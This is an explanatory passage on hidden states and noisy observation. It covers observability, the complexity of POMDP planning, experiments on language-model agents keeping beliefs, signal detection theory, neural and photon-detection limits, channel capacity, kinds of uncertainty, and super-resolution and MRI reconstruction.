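Kálmán's test covers any system in which the next state is a fixed matrix A times the present one, and the reading is a fixed matrix C times the state. A system with n state variables is observable exactly when n of the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent. The ship is observable from position readings, which give the independent rows (1, 0) and (1, Δt), but not from velocity readings, which give (0, 1) twice.

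The test gives a yes or no, but noise makes observability a matter of degree. If each position reading has a typical error of 50 metres, two readings a minute apart give the speed to within about 2.3 knots, too rough to be much use. Readings ten minutes apart give it to within about 0.23 knots, if the ship held its speed and course.

### Hidden states make planning hard

An agent with a perfect model and a perfect belief may still be unable to work out what to do. When it can see the state, planning is fairly easy, because a computer can work backwards from the last step and find the best action for each state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles to planning when the state is hidden: the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality.

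If a planner considers every possible history, the number it must consider multiplies with each step. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible noises, so 20 moves allow 6²⁰ histories, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A planner can work with beliefs instead, but there are infinitely many of them. Rounding each probability to the nearest tenth still leaves 92,378 possible beliefs for 10 states and about 63 billion for 50.

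Several theorems show that no method avoids this difficulty in every case. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that such problems can take exponential time, though nobody has proved it. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites another 1987 result, which shows that the best plan may be too long to write down unless two classes of problem that most experts think are different are the same.

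If the agent acts forever, the problem becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no program can tell, for every POMDP, whether some plan's value reaches a given threshold. When rewards are discounted, those in the far future hardly count, so a computer can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy by planning far enough ahead. But it can't always determine whether the best value exactly equals the threshold or falls just below it.

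Finding a nearly optimal plan can be hard too. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved that no fast method can guarantee a plan within a fixed fraction of the best for every POMDP unless P = PSPACE. Hardly anyone believes that P = PSPACE, because every problem in PSPACE would then have a fast solution. Methods can still work well in practice without such a guarantee, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing ones are fast and nearly optimal on many problems.

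### How better sensors save computing

Golowich and colleagues noticed that in one of the 1987 proofs, the agent in the hard cases gets no information about the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. The data processing inequality implies that a noisy sensor can't make two beliefs easier to tell apart. Their condition limits how much harder it can make it. For some number γ above zero, and any two beliefs b and b′,

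‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖

Here Ob is the set of probabilities that belief b gives to the possible observations, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

Under this condition, old observations soon stop mattering. Two agents that start with different beliefs and see the same observations will come to agree. Golowich and colleagues proved that if one of them began with no idea of the state, their expected disagreement after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. With ten states and γ = 1/2, this bound falls below 0.1 within 72 steps. A planner therefore needs only a window of recent observations and actions.

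This reduces the planning time from exponential to quasi-polynomial, roughly n raised to the power log n for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ, though neither is practical. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better, under a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Rohatgi, in *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, extended the result to agents that must learn the model as they go, and concluded that the worst cases are intractable because their observations are uninformative. When a planning problem is too hard for any computer, adding a sensor may therefore help more than using a faster computer.

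Golowich and colleagues showed that planning can take exponential time when the only guarantee is that every pair of states gives different observations on average. Suppose a lamp shows red in state A, green in state B, and either colour with equal probability in state C. The probability of red is different in each state, but an agent that is sure of C expects the same colours as one that thinks A and B are equally likely.

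Their condition also fails whenever there are more states than possible observations, as in any building with identical corridors. Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that covers many such cases. They call a sensor ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. If no observation can come from more than three states, guessing at random among those states gives ρ = 1/3.

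With ρ = 1/3, the chance that 12 guesses in a row are all wrong is below 1%. The planner never learns which guess was right, but it can keep track of how long ago the last correct one probably was and work forward from there. This again gives quasi-polynomial planning time for any fixed ρ. A computer can quickly find the best ρ for a given sensor, so engineers can check in advance whether the result applies. Finding the best γ, by contrast, is NP-hard. A completely blind agent with 1,000 states can still guess correctly one time in 1,000, but the guarantee is useless at that ρ.

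### Do language models keep sound beliefs?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now often work as agents that call tools, read the results and choose the next step. Much of what affects which step is right is hidden from them, such as whether a web service is down or just busy. Three projects from 2026 tested the effect of giving such an agent an explicit belief or a model of its world.

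Chattopadhayay and Halder tested three versions of a GPT-4o agent on the tiger problem. The first received only the latest sound, the second also kept notes in ordinary words about what it believed, and the third received exact probabilities from a separate program that did the Bayesian updating. Each version played the same 40 games.

| Agent | Found the treasure | Average listens |
|---|---|---|
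| Latest noise only | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Notes in words | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |

The first two agents opened a door on the first turn of every game, trusting a single noise that is wrong 15% of the time. With the exact probabilities, GPT-4o usually waited for more evidence. The advantage is less secure than the table suggests, because the third agent found the treasure in only 21 of 25 games when it was rerun. Chattopadhayay and Halder also lacked the budget to test agents that reason step by step or see the full record of play. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a language model can track a belief by itself, and even less about the much stronger models of late 2026.

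The separate program in that experiment already had the correct model of the game. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the POMDP as code after seeing ten example runs, but never the hidden states. Their system, Pinductor, uses each draft model to maintain a belief about the hidden state, checks how well the draft predicts the recorded observations, and sends the failures back to the language model for repair. A conventional planner then uses the finished model to choose actions.

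On most tasks, Pinductor did about as well as a rival system that saw the hidden states while learning. Both won 67% of games on an easy version of Minesweeper. Language models that chose actions directly, without a model of the task, did well only on short tasks.

The failures are more informative, because Six and colleagues could trace them to different causes. In a block-stacking task, Pinductor won 60% of games and its rival won 100%. Part of the gap arose because the example runs lacked an observation that would settle what the gripper does at the end of the row. On harder Minesweeper boards, even the true model failed when the researchers ran it through the same belief tracker and planner, so the agent needed better computation there.

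*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store notes between tasks. If such an agent gets a few timeouts and records that a service has failed, it stops using the service and never finds out that the problem was temporary. The paper's agent instead stores competing explanations, each with a probability. On simulated household tasks, it succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory system and 22.4% with no memory.

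Those stored numbers are not beliefs in the strict sense. The language model estimates how strongly each observation supports an explanation, and the system raises the stored probability p by the rule

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − evidence)

up to a maximum of 0.99. The probabilities of rival explanations needn't add up to one, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The rule also treats each new report as independent evidence, so ten timeouts with one cause count as ten separate confirmations. The experiment shows that keeping alternatives open helps an agent, even when its probabilities are rough.

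### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

An agent's behaviour may reveal a world model even if the agent doesn't store it in a recognisable form. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues in its central theorem that agents contain a world model if they can achieve a wide enough range of goals in a world they fully observe. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random.

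The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose an examiner wants to estimate the probability p that pressing a button in a certain room opens a hatch. The examiner gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: it can move left first and have the hatch open on at most k of the next 100 presses, or move right first and have it open on more than k. A competent agent favours the likelier bet, so its preferred first move switches when k passes roughly 100p. The examiner tries every k to find the switch and so estimate p. If the true value is 0.3 and the agent always does at least 80% as well as possible, the estimate will be within about 0.08. With 10,000 presses, it will be within 0.007. The examiner can repeat this for every action in every state.

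The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. A blind agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button in the right room often enough, and may win its bet without knowing it. It only has to get the first move right, which requires knowing p.

If the goals refer to observations instead, the theorem fails. In a world where everything looks the same, all behaviour produces the same observations, so an agent can perform perfectly on such goals and know nothing about the underlying states. The theorem also doesn't explain how a blind agent could have learned p. Training it by rewarding success would require someone to see the states that the agent can't.

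## How much does noise hide from a perfect observer?

Good planning helps an agent cope with a noisy sensor, but noise still limits how often any observer can be right. Researchers can calculate that limit with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. They compare real observers with an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant probabilities and uses them without error.

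### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a radar measures the strength of the echo from one patch of water. When the water is empty, the readings follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A boat raises the average to 2 but leaves the shape and spread of the curve unchanged, so the two curves overlap. A reading of 1 is equally likely with or without a boat, so even an ideal observer can't learn from it whether a boat is there.

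The officer needs a criterion, a strength above which an echo counts as a boat. With the criterion at 1, the officer detects 84% of boats (hits) and mistakes empty water for a boat 16% of the time (false alarms). Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but makes the officer miss more boats, and lowering it does the opposite.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50% |
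| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both curves are normal with equal spread, an experimenter can calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is about 2. Every row of the table gives the same d′, because the criterion affects the two rates but not the sensor.

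The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the officer along the curve, while a better sensor raises the whole curve. The area under the curve is 0.92 when d′ is 2. Gichoya and colleagues used this area to score their X-ray networks. The sensitive and strict radar alarms compared earlier both have a d′ of about 2.9, so they behave almost like one detector with two settings.

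### The best test and the best criterion

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which test detects the most boats for a given rate of false alarms. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading x if a boat is present divided by its probability if none is. For the two bell curves above,

L(x) = P(x | boat) / P(x | no boat) = e^(2x − 2)

The best test sounds the alarm whenever L exceeds some threshold. Adding a reading to the set that triggers the alarm increases false alarms in proportion to how often empty water produces that reading, and increases hits in proportion to how often boats produce it. The officer gets the most hits by choosing the readings that add the most hits per false alarm, until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

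In this example L rises with x, so the best test is to look for strong echoes. If boats instead made echoes more variable without changing their average strength, the best test would be to look for very weak echoes as well as very strong ones.

Neyman and Pearson's result leaves the threshold open. To minimise the average cost of mistakes, the officer should act as if a boat is there when

L(x) > [P(no boat) / P(boat)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

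With boats present 1% of the time, this gives the following criteria.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold for L | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

When missing a boat is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the ideal observer misses nine boats in ten, because boats are so rare. So an observer with a high miss rate isn't necessarily careless or using a poor sensor.

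### How much averaging helps

The officer can also take more readings. If their errors are independent, the average of n readings has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading. The average's typical error therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and d′ grows as √n. Averaging four readings raises d′ from 2 to 4, and a criterion halfway between the two means gives 2.3% misses and 2.3% false alarms.

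Readings often share some of their error, as when several antennas on one ship pick up the same breaking wave. Suppose every pair of readings has a correlation ρ. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the mean is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The variance never falls below ρσ², however large n becomes. At ρ = 0.1, ten readings are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. Adding more readings never brings the total above ten. Enlarging a biased sample of people has a similar drawback, since the new members share the error already in the sample.

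Shared noise can also help if the readings respond differently to the boat. Suppose a second antenna picks up the same interference but none of the boat's echo. It can't detect boats by itself, but the officer can use its reading to subtract interference from the first antenna's. If the noise in the two readings has a correlation of 0.8, combining them in the best way raises d′ from 2 to 3.3.

### Does shared noise limit the brain?

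A single nerve cell can often distinguish two stimuli about as well as a trained person or animal can. This is puzzling because averaging over many cells should do much better. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons and found that their random variations had an average correlation of 0.12. By the formula above, averaging any number of such neurons can reduce noise no more than averaging about eight independent ones.

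That formula assumes all the neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way. Real neurons differ, so the brain might be able to subtract much of the shared noise. In 2014 Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed that the only noise that creates a ceiling is noise that alters the neurons' activity exactly as a real change in the stimulus would. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, proved this for ever larger samples from a fixed population of neurons.

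Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, found signs of a ceiling. They recorded about 330 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were watching moving stripes. They used a measure of information related to d′², which grows in proportion to the number of neurons when the noise is independent. In the recordings it grew more slowly. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations, growth became proportional. The curve that best fitted the real data was

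I_N = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I_∞)

where N is the number of neurons, c is the information each would add without the limiting noise, and I_∞ is the ceiling. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would provide 95% of the available information, in an area that has hundreds of thousands.

However, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) made larger recordings, of up to 50,000 neurons at once, in *High precision coding in visual cortex*. From this activity, they could distinguish stripes whose angles differed by only 0.35 degrees, while mice trained to report differences in angle needed about 29 degrees. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the mice's performance was limited by how later parts of the brain use the signals, not by noise in the visual cortex.

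Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed recordings from that project, with about 20,000 neurons from each of five mice. They found that information would keep growing as the population grew. In one mouse it grew roughly as N^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons would increase it by about 43%. They also tested a method that Rumyantsev and colleagues had used in 2020 to find a ceiling, and it showed a ceiling even in simulated data that had none.

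This weakens the case for a ceiling but doesn't settle it, because both sides extrapolate beyond the neurons they recorded. Some ceiling must exist, as Moosavi and colleagues accept, because by the data processing inequality the cortex cannot contain more information about the stripes than the eyes send it. The dispute is over whether noise within the cortex imposes a lower ceiling.

### Is the limit in the signal or in the observer?

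Ideal-observer analysis addresses this question directly. A researcher calculates the best d′ that the signal allows and compares it with the d′ a person achieves. The usual score is efficiency, which *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines as

efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

Since d′² is proportional to the number of independent readings, someone with 50% efficiency does as well as an ideal observer with half the data. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites a measured efficiency of 83%, with a standard error of 15 points, for noticing a small increase in contrast, so most of the limit on performance in that task came from the signal. For detecting symmetry, the efficiency was 50%.

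Researchers can also calculate how well an ideal observer could perform using the signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells. According to *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*, this analysis separates information lost in the eye from inefficient decisions later.

White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, separated the causes of error by repeating trials. They and a third person judged which of two natural images looked farther away, and saw each of 10,000 trials twice. If someone made the same mistake both times, the images probably caused it, whereas a mistake made only once suggests noise inside the observer. The images caused a larger share of the error when depth varied more within them. The three people also tended to respond alike to the same images.

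### How few photons can a person see?

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne used very dim flashes to test the limit of human vision. According to *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (2018), the flashes contained between 50 and 400 photons on average. An ideal observer at the surface of the eye, in complete darkness, would almost never miss a flash. But the eye loses most of the photons before its rods, the cells used for night vision, can absorb them.

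Nobody could count the photons absorbed from a single flash. The number varies randomly around an average proportional to the flash's brightness, and the experimenters used this variation to estimate how many photons a person needs to see a flash. Raising the chance of seeing a flash from 8% to 98% would take about 45 times as much light if one photon were enough, but four times as much if six were needed. The volunteers' responses fitted a threshold of five to seven photons.

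Even an observer with a perfectly steady threshold of six photons would see only 55% of flashes that average six absorbed photons. Much of the inconsistency in people's answers could therefore come from variation in the light. The flashes fell on about 500 rods, so two photons would rarely hit the same one. This was early evidence that a rod can respond to a single photon.

According to *Testing the limits of human vision*, the threshold of five to seven photons is probably too high. Nerve cells in the eye are active even in the dark, so cautious people may need more light before they report seeing any, to avoid false alarms. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* attributes the range of human estimates, from one photon to about a dozen, to differences in how cautious people are.

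In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested whether people could detect single photons. Their source produced photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon of a pair while the other went towards the volunteer's eye, so the researchers knew when they had sent exactly one. The volunteer heard two beeps and had to choose which one came with the photon, so a general readiness to report seeing light didn't improve the score.

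Three volunteers were right in 51.6% of 2,420 single-photon trials, where guessing would give 50%. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing was 0.0545, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the roughly 250 trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time, and the corresponding probability was 0.001. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An ideal observer who recognised every such signal and guessed on the other trials would score 53%.

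Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) dispute the result in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*. Their five volunteers needed less extra light to tell two dim flashes apart than to detect one flash in darkness. If the visual system added up all the photon signals, detecting a flash in darkness would take less extra light, because the number of photons varies more in brighter flashes. Recordings from primate retinas showed the same pattern in the cells that respond to increases in light. In the researchers' model, this happens because the retina passes on a signal only if at least two photons arrive close together among about 2,000 rods.

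Such a threshold discards single photons, but also so much noise that these cells detect flashes almost as well as cells without it. Kilpeläinen and colleagues also repeated the single-photon experiment with more trials and found only chance performance, though they had not yet published those results in full. The question remains open, and physicists at Leiden are testing it again (Vanderleek, 2025, *One photon in a sea of darkness*).

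### Why a sender can overcome noise

Noise is much less of an obstacle when the sender helps. On the telephone line described earlier, the listener mishears one coin toss in a hundred. If the caller repeats each result three times and the listener takes the majority, the error rate falls to 0.03%, and with five repetitions it falls to 0.001%.

Every noisy channel has a capacity, the most mutual information it can convey per use. Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, by coding long messages as a whole, and that this is impossible above capacity. The telephone line has a capacity of 0.919 bits per call, so reporting a long series of coin tosses takes only about 1.09 calls per toss.

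The sender and listener agree in advance on a list of codewords, each a sequence of n calls. In a long sequence, the line corrupts about 1% of the calls, which can happen in roughly 2^(0.081n) typical ways. The listener could hear any of 2ⁿ sequences, so there is room for about 2^(0.919n) codewords whose corrupted versions hardly overlap. The listener can then identify the original by finding the closest codeword. Shannon showed that codewords picked at random would usually work, but engineers needed decades to find practical codes that come close to capacity.

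A radar's designers can change the pulses it sends but not how a fishing boat reflects them, so the boat's echo may be hard to distinguish from a wave's. If the boat carries a transponder that broadcasts its position in a digital code, it becomes a cooperating sender, and the officer no longer has to rely on the echo.

### When is error irreducible?

In machine learning, irreducible error is the error left to the best possible predictor that uses a given set of inputs. When a program predicts a number Y from inputs X and pays for the squared error, its average penalty splits into two parts:

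E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here f(X) is the program's prediction, E means an average, and E[Y | X] is the average of Y among cases with the same inputs. The first part is irreducible because it is the scatter in Y among cases that look identical to the program, so a better program can reduce only the second part.

In the radar example, if a boat is present half the time, the lowest possible error rate is 16%. Adding a second radar of the same quality with independent noise raises d′ from 2 to 2.8 and cuts the lowest error rate to 8%. The 16% is therefore a limit only for an observer with one radar. Researchers who try to predict people's lives also have to ask which inputs they have left out.

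People rarely know the true probabilities, so they usually can't calculate the irreducible error of a real task. They also can't infer it from a program's failure to improve, as the language models' results on rule 30 showed.

### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) are hard to separate because the same uncertainty can move from one category to the other. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as aleatoric. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly points out that a scientific model that tracks more variables may explain what a simpler one treats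 as noise.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, which assign probability 1 to opposite answers. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many models remain.

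*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category. An officer's uncertainty about the gyrocompass's constant error is of this kind. It isn't aleatoric, because nothing is random once the offset is known, but more data from the same compass won't reduce it. Only a different observation, such as the lighthouse bearing, will. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which observations the agent can obtain.

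Some researchers want to replace the two categories, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual view contains contradictions and proposes an alternative. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the two terms cover at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how much more data would help, how well the predictor performs, and how scattered the data are. Defenders reply that the terms work if people first specify what can change, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the range of models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* likewise calls uncertainty reducible only with respect to a stated resource.

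The defenders answer the coin example, but they also concede that "irreducible" means little by itself. The two categories also don't cover every mistake. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model includes the right variables and categories. The officer who mistook a power cable for a ship had this problem.

The photon experiments show how a new observation can remove noise that seemed irreducible. In 1942 nobody could know how many photons a given flash contained, so the variation from flash to flash limited how well anyone could predict whether a person would see it. Tinsley and colleagues still couldn't control when their source would emit a pair of photons, but by detecting one photon of the pair, they could tell when they had sent exactly one towards the eye.

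## Can detail finer than a sensor's resolution be recovered?

Averaging many readings reduces noise, but it cannot separate two boats that appear as the same single blip on every radar sweep. Yet some microscopes now show details ten times smaller than their lenses can resolve, and hospital scanners produce sharp images from a fraction of the usual number of measurements. How far to trust the extra detail depends on where it comes from.

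### Two waves with the same readings

Suppose a sensor takes 10 readings a second of a wave that rises and falls 7 times a second (7 Hz). A 3 Hz wave would give exactly the same readings.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 3 Hz wave | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 |
| Height of the 7 Hz wave | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 |

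Between readings, the 7 Hz wave moves forward by 0.7 of a cycle, which leaves it where it would be if it had moved back by 0.3. The 3 Hz wave moves forward by 0.3, and a cosine has the same height either way. In symbols, the nth reading is

cos(2π × 7n/10) = cos(2πn − 2π × 3n/10) = cos(2π × 3n/10)

A sensor that takes ten readings a second can get the same readings from a 7 Hz wave as from a 3 Hz one. Engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards. The sampling theorem shows how to avoid it. If a signal contains only frequencies below B, then 2B evenly spaced readings a second determine it completely, including its values between the readings. Ten readings a second are therefore enough for a signal that contains only frequencies below 5 Hz. Engineers filter out higher frequencies before they sample, because afterwards nobody can tell the 7 Hz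 wave from a real 3 Hz one.

Nobody can tell from the readings alone whether the wave is 3 Hz or 7 Hz. Someone who already knows that it lies between 5 and 10 Hz can rule out 3 Hz. One more reading, at 0.05 seconds, would also distinguish them, because the 3 Hz wave is then at 0.59 and the 7 Hz wave at −0.59.

A microscope loses fine detail for a different reason. Fine stripes deflect light sideways, and the closer together they are, the more sharply they deflect it. Once the stripes are close enough, the deflected light misses the lens and the image shows an even grey. This is the diffraction limit, and Ernst Abbe's formula gives the smallest spacing that a lens can show:

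d = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light of 550 nanometres and an excellent lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4 give a limit of 196 nanometres. Violet light of 400 nanometres lowers it to 143, but many proteins are less than 10 nanometres across. Higher magnification or more camera pixels only produce a larger picture of the same blur.

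### Changes that leave no trace

In many imaging problems, each reading is a weighted sum of the brightness of different parts of the scene. If x lists the brightness of every pixel, the readings are y = Ax, where the matrix A holds the weights. The null space of the measurement is the set of changes v for which Av = 0. Adding any of these changes to the scene leaves the readings unchanged, since A(x + v) = Ax.

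If a sensor measures only the sum of two pixels and reads 10, the pixels could be (10, 0), (5, 5) or (2, 8). Moving brightness from one pixel to the other never changes the reading, so the sensor's null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1). An algorithm given only the reading receives 10 in every case, so it must give the same answer each time, and that answer can be right for only one of the scenes. Choosing at random doesn't help either, by the data processing inequality.

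Knowing something about the scene can help. Brightness can't be negative, so a reading of 0 would mean that both pixels are dark.

Some detail can be recovered only if the readings are very precise. Suppose one sensor measures a + b and a second measures a + 1.01b, where a and b are the values of two pixels. Subtracting the first reading from the second leaves 0.01b, so exact readings would reveal both values. But if each reading has a typical error of 0.1, the estimate of b has a typical error of 14. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Sharpening a blurred photograph is often ill-conditioned because restoring the faint detail also magnifies the noise.

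### Assuming that the scene is simple

Suppose an observer knows that only one pixel in a row of 100 is lit. Two readings are enough to find it, the total brightness and the sum of each pixel's brightness multiplied by its position in the row. If the readings are 7 and 294, the lit pixel has a brightness of 7 and is number 42, since 294/7 = 42.

Compressed sensing extends this trick to scenes with more than one bright spot. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, in *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2006), studied signals made of k spikes at unknown places among N positions. They proved that a computer can almost always recover such a signal exactly from a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to k log N. Searching for the signal with the fewest spikes that fits these frequencies would take too long, so the computer looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute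 values, which is usually the same signal. David Donoho published closely related results, also in 2006.

Two scenes with at most k spikes each can differ in at most 2k places. If every change in the null space, meaning every change that leaves the readings the same, affects more than 2k places, then no two such scenes can give the same readings. A large enough set of random measurements almost always has this property. Most photographs and medical scans aren't sparse as they stand, because few of their pixels are dark, but they become nearly sparse when a computer rewrites them as a sum of wavelets, which are small patterns of light and dark at different sizes. Most of the wavelets contribute almost nothing to the image.

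If the assumption is wrong, the method can give a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose pixels 41 and 43 are both lit, each with a brightness of 3.5. The readings are again 7 and 294, so the method reports that only pixel 42 is lit, when it is actually dark.

### Switching molecules on and off

Biologists often attach fluorescent molecules to the proteins they want to see. When thousands of these molecules glow at once, their blurred images merge. In 2006 three groups, one led by Eric Betzig, made only a few molecules glow at a time, so the images rarely overlapped.

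Each molecule still appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but its centre can be located much more precisely than that. If each photon lands at random around the centre with a typical error of 90 nanometres, the average position of 1,000 photons has a typical error of 90/√1,000, or about 3 nanometres. The microscope records thousands of frames with different molecules glowing in each, and a computer plots all the centres on one map. In practice such maps can separate details about 20 nanometres apart. Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner and Stefan Hell. Hell's microscope uses a second beam of light to switch off every molecule except those in a tiny spot, and scans that spot across the specimen.

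Betzig's method gets new information by imaging the molecules at different times, without a better lens, so the specimen has to stay still while the frames accumulate. The method also assumes that each blur comes from a single molecule. If two neighbours glow together, the computer may plot one false molecule between them, just as it reported pixel 42 when 41 and 43 were lit.

### Measuring the same light differently

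Astronomers can't switch stars on and off to image them one at a time. In *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources*, Tsang, Nair and Lu (2015) asked how precisely anyone could measure the separation of two equally bright sources whose images overlap.

A camera records where each photon lands. If each source alone makes a bell-shaped blur with standard deviation σ, two sources a distance d apart make a combined blur with variance σ² + d²/4. When d is small, this is hardly wider than the blur from one source. With N photons, the typical error in the estimate of d is about

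2√2 σ² / (d√N)

which grows without limit as the sources move together.

Tsang and colleagues showed that a different measurement of the same light has a typical error of only 2σ/√N, however close the sources are. A device sorts the light by the shape of its wave before counting photons. All the light from a single source at the centre goes to one output. Two sources on either side of the centre send about d²/(16σ²) of their photons to the other outputs, which would otherwise be dark, so even a few photons stand out.

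To measure a separation of a tenth of σ to within 10%, the sorting device needs about 40,000 photons and an ordinary camera needs about 8 million. So the camera discards information that is in the light. The device's advantage depends on knowing that there are exactly two equally bright sources and where their midpoint is. If the device is misaligned, even a single source sends light into the outputs that should be dark.

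### When a trained network fills the gaps

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strength of various wave patterns in an image of the body, and a computer adds the waves together to form the picture. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that the scanner collects these measurements one line at a time and at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. Sampling theory sets a minimum number of lines. Engineers can collect fewer by adding receiver coils, which provide real extra observations, or by compressed sensing. More recently, they have trained neural networks on complete scans to fill in what a fast scan leaves out.

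An image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 102,400 unknowns. With one coil and a quarter of that many measurements, there are at least 76,800 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. Such changes make up the null space, also called the kernel. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that any reconstruction method that accurately reproduces a detail the scanner barely registers will also insert that detail into images where it doesn't belong.

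To prove this, suppose the detail changes the readings by at most δ, and the method reproduces the image containing it to within δ. Suppose also that any change in the readings changes the method's output by at most L times as much. If the scanner then images the same scene without the detail, with noise of at most δ, the readings differ from those of the detailed scene by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The method's output for the plain scene is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of the image containing the detail, even though the detail is absent.

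To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a brain image to which they had added a thumb and a small Mickey Mouse. The simulated scanner took 20% of the full measurements. The thumb clearly affected these measurements, but Mickey Mouse didn't because it lay in their null space. The trained network added Mickey Mouse to scans of the brain without it, but didn't add the thumb to scans that lacked one.

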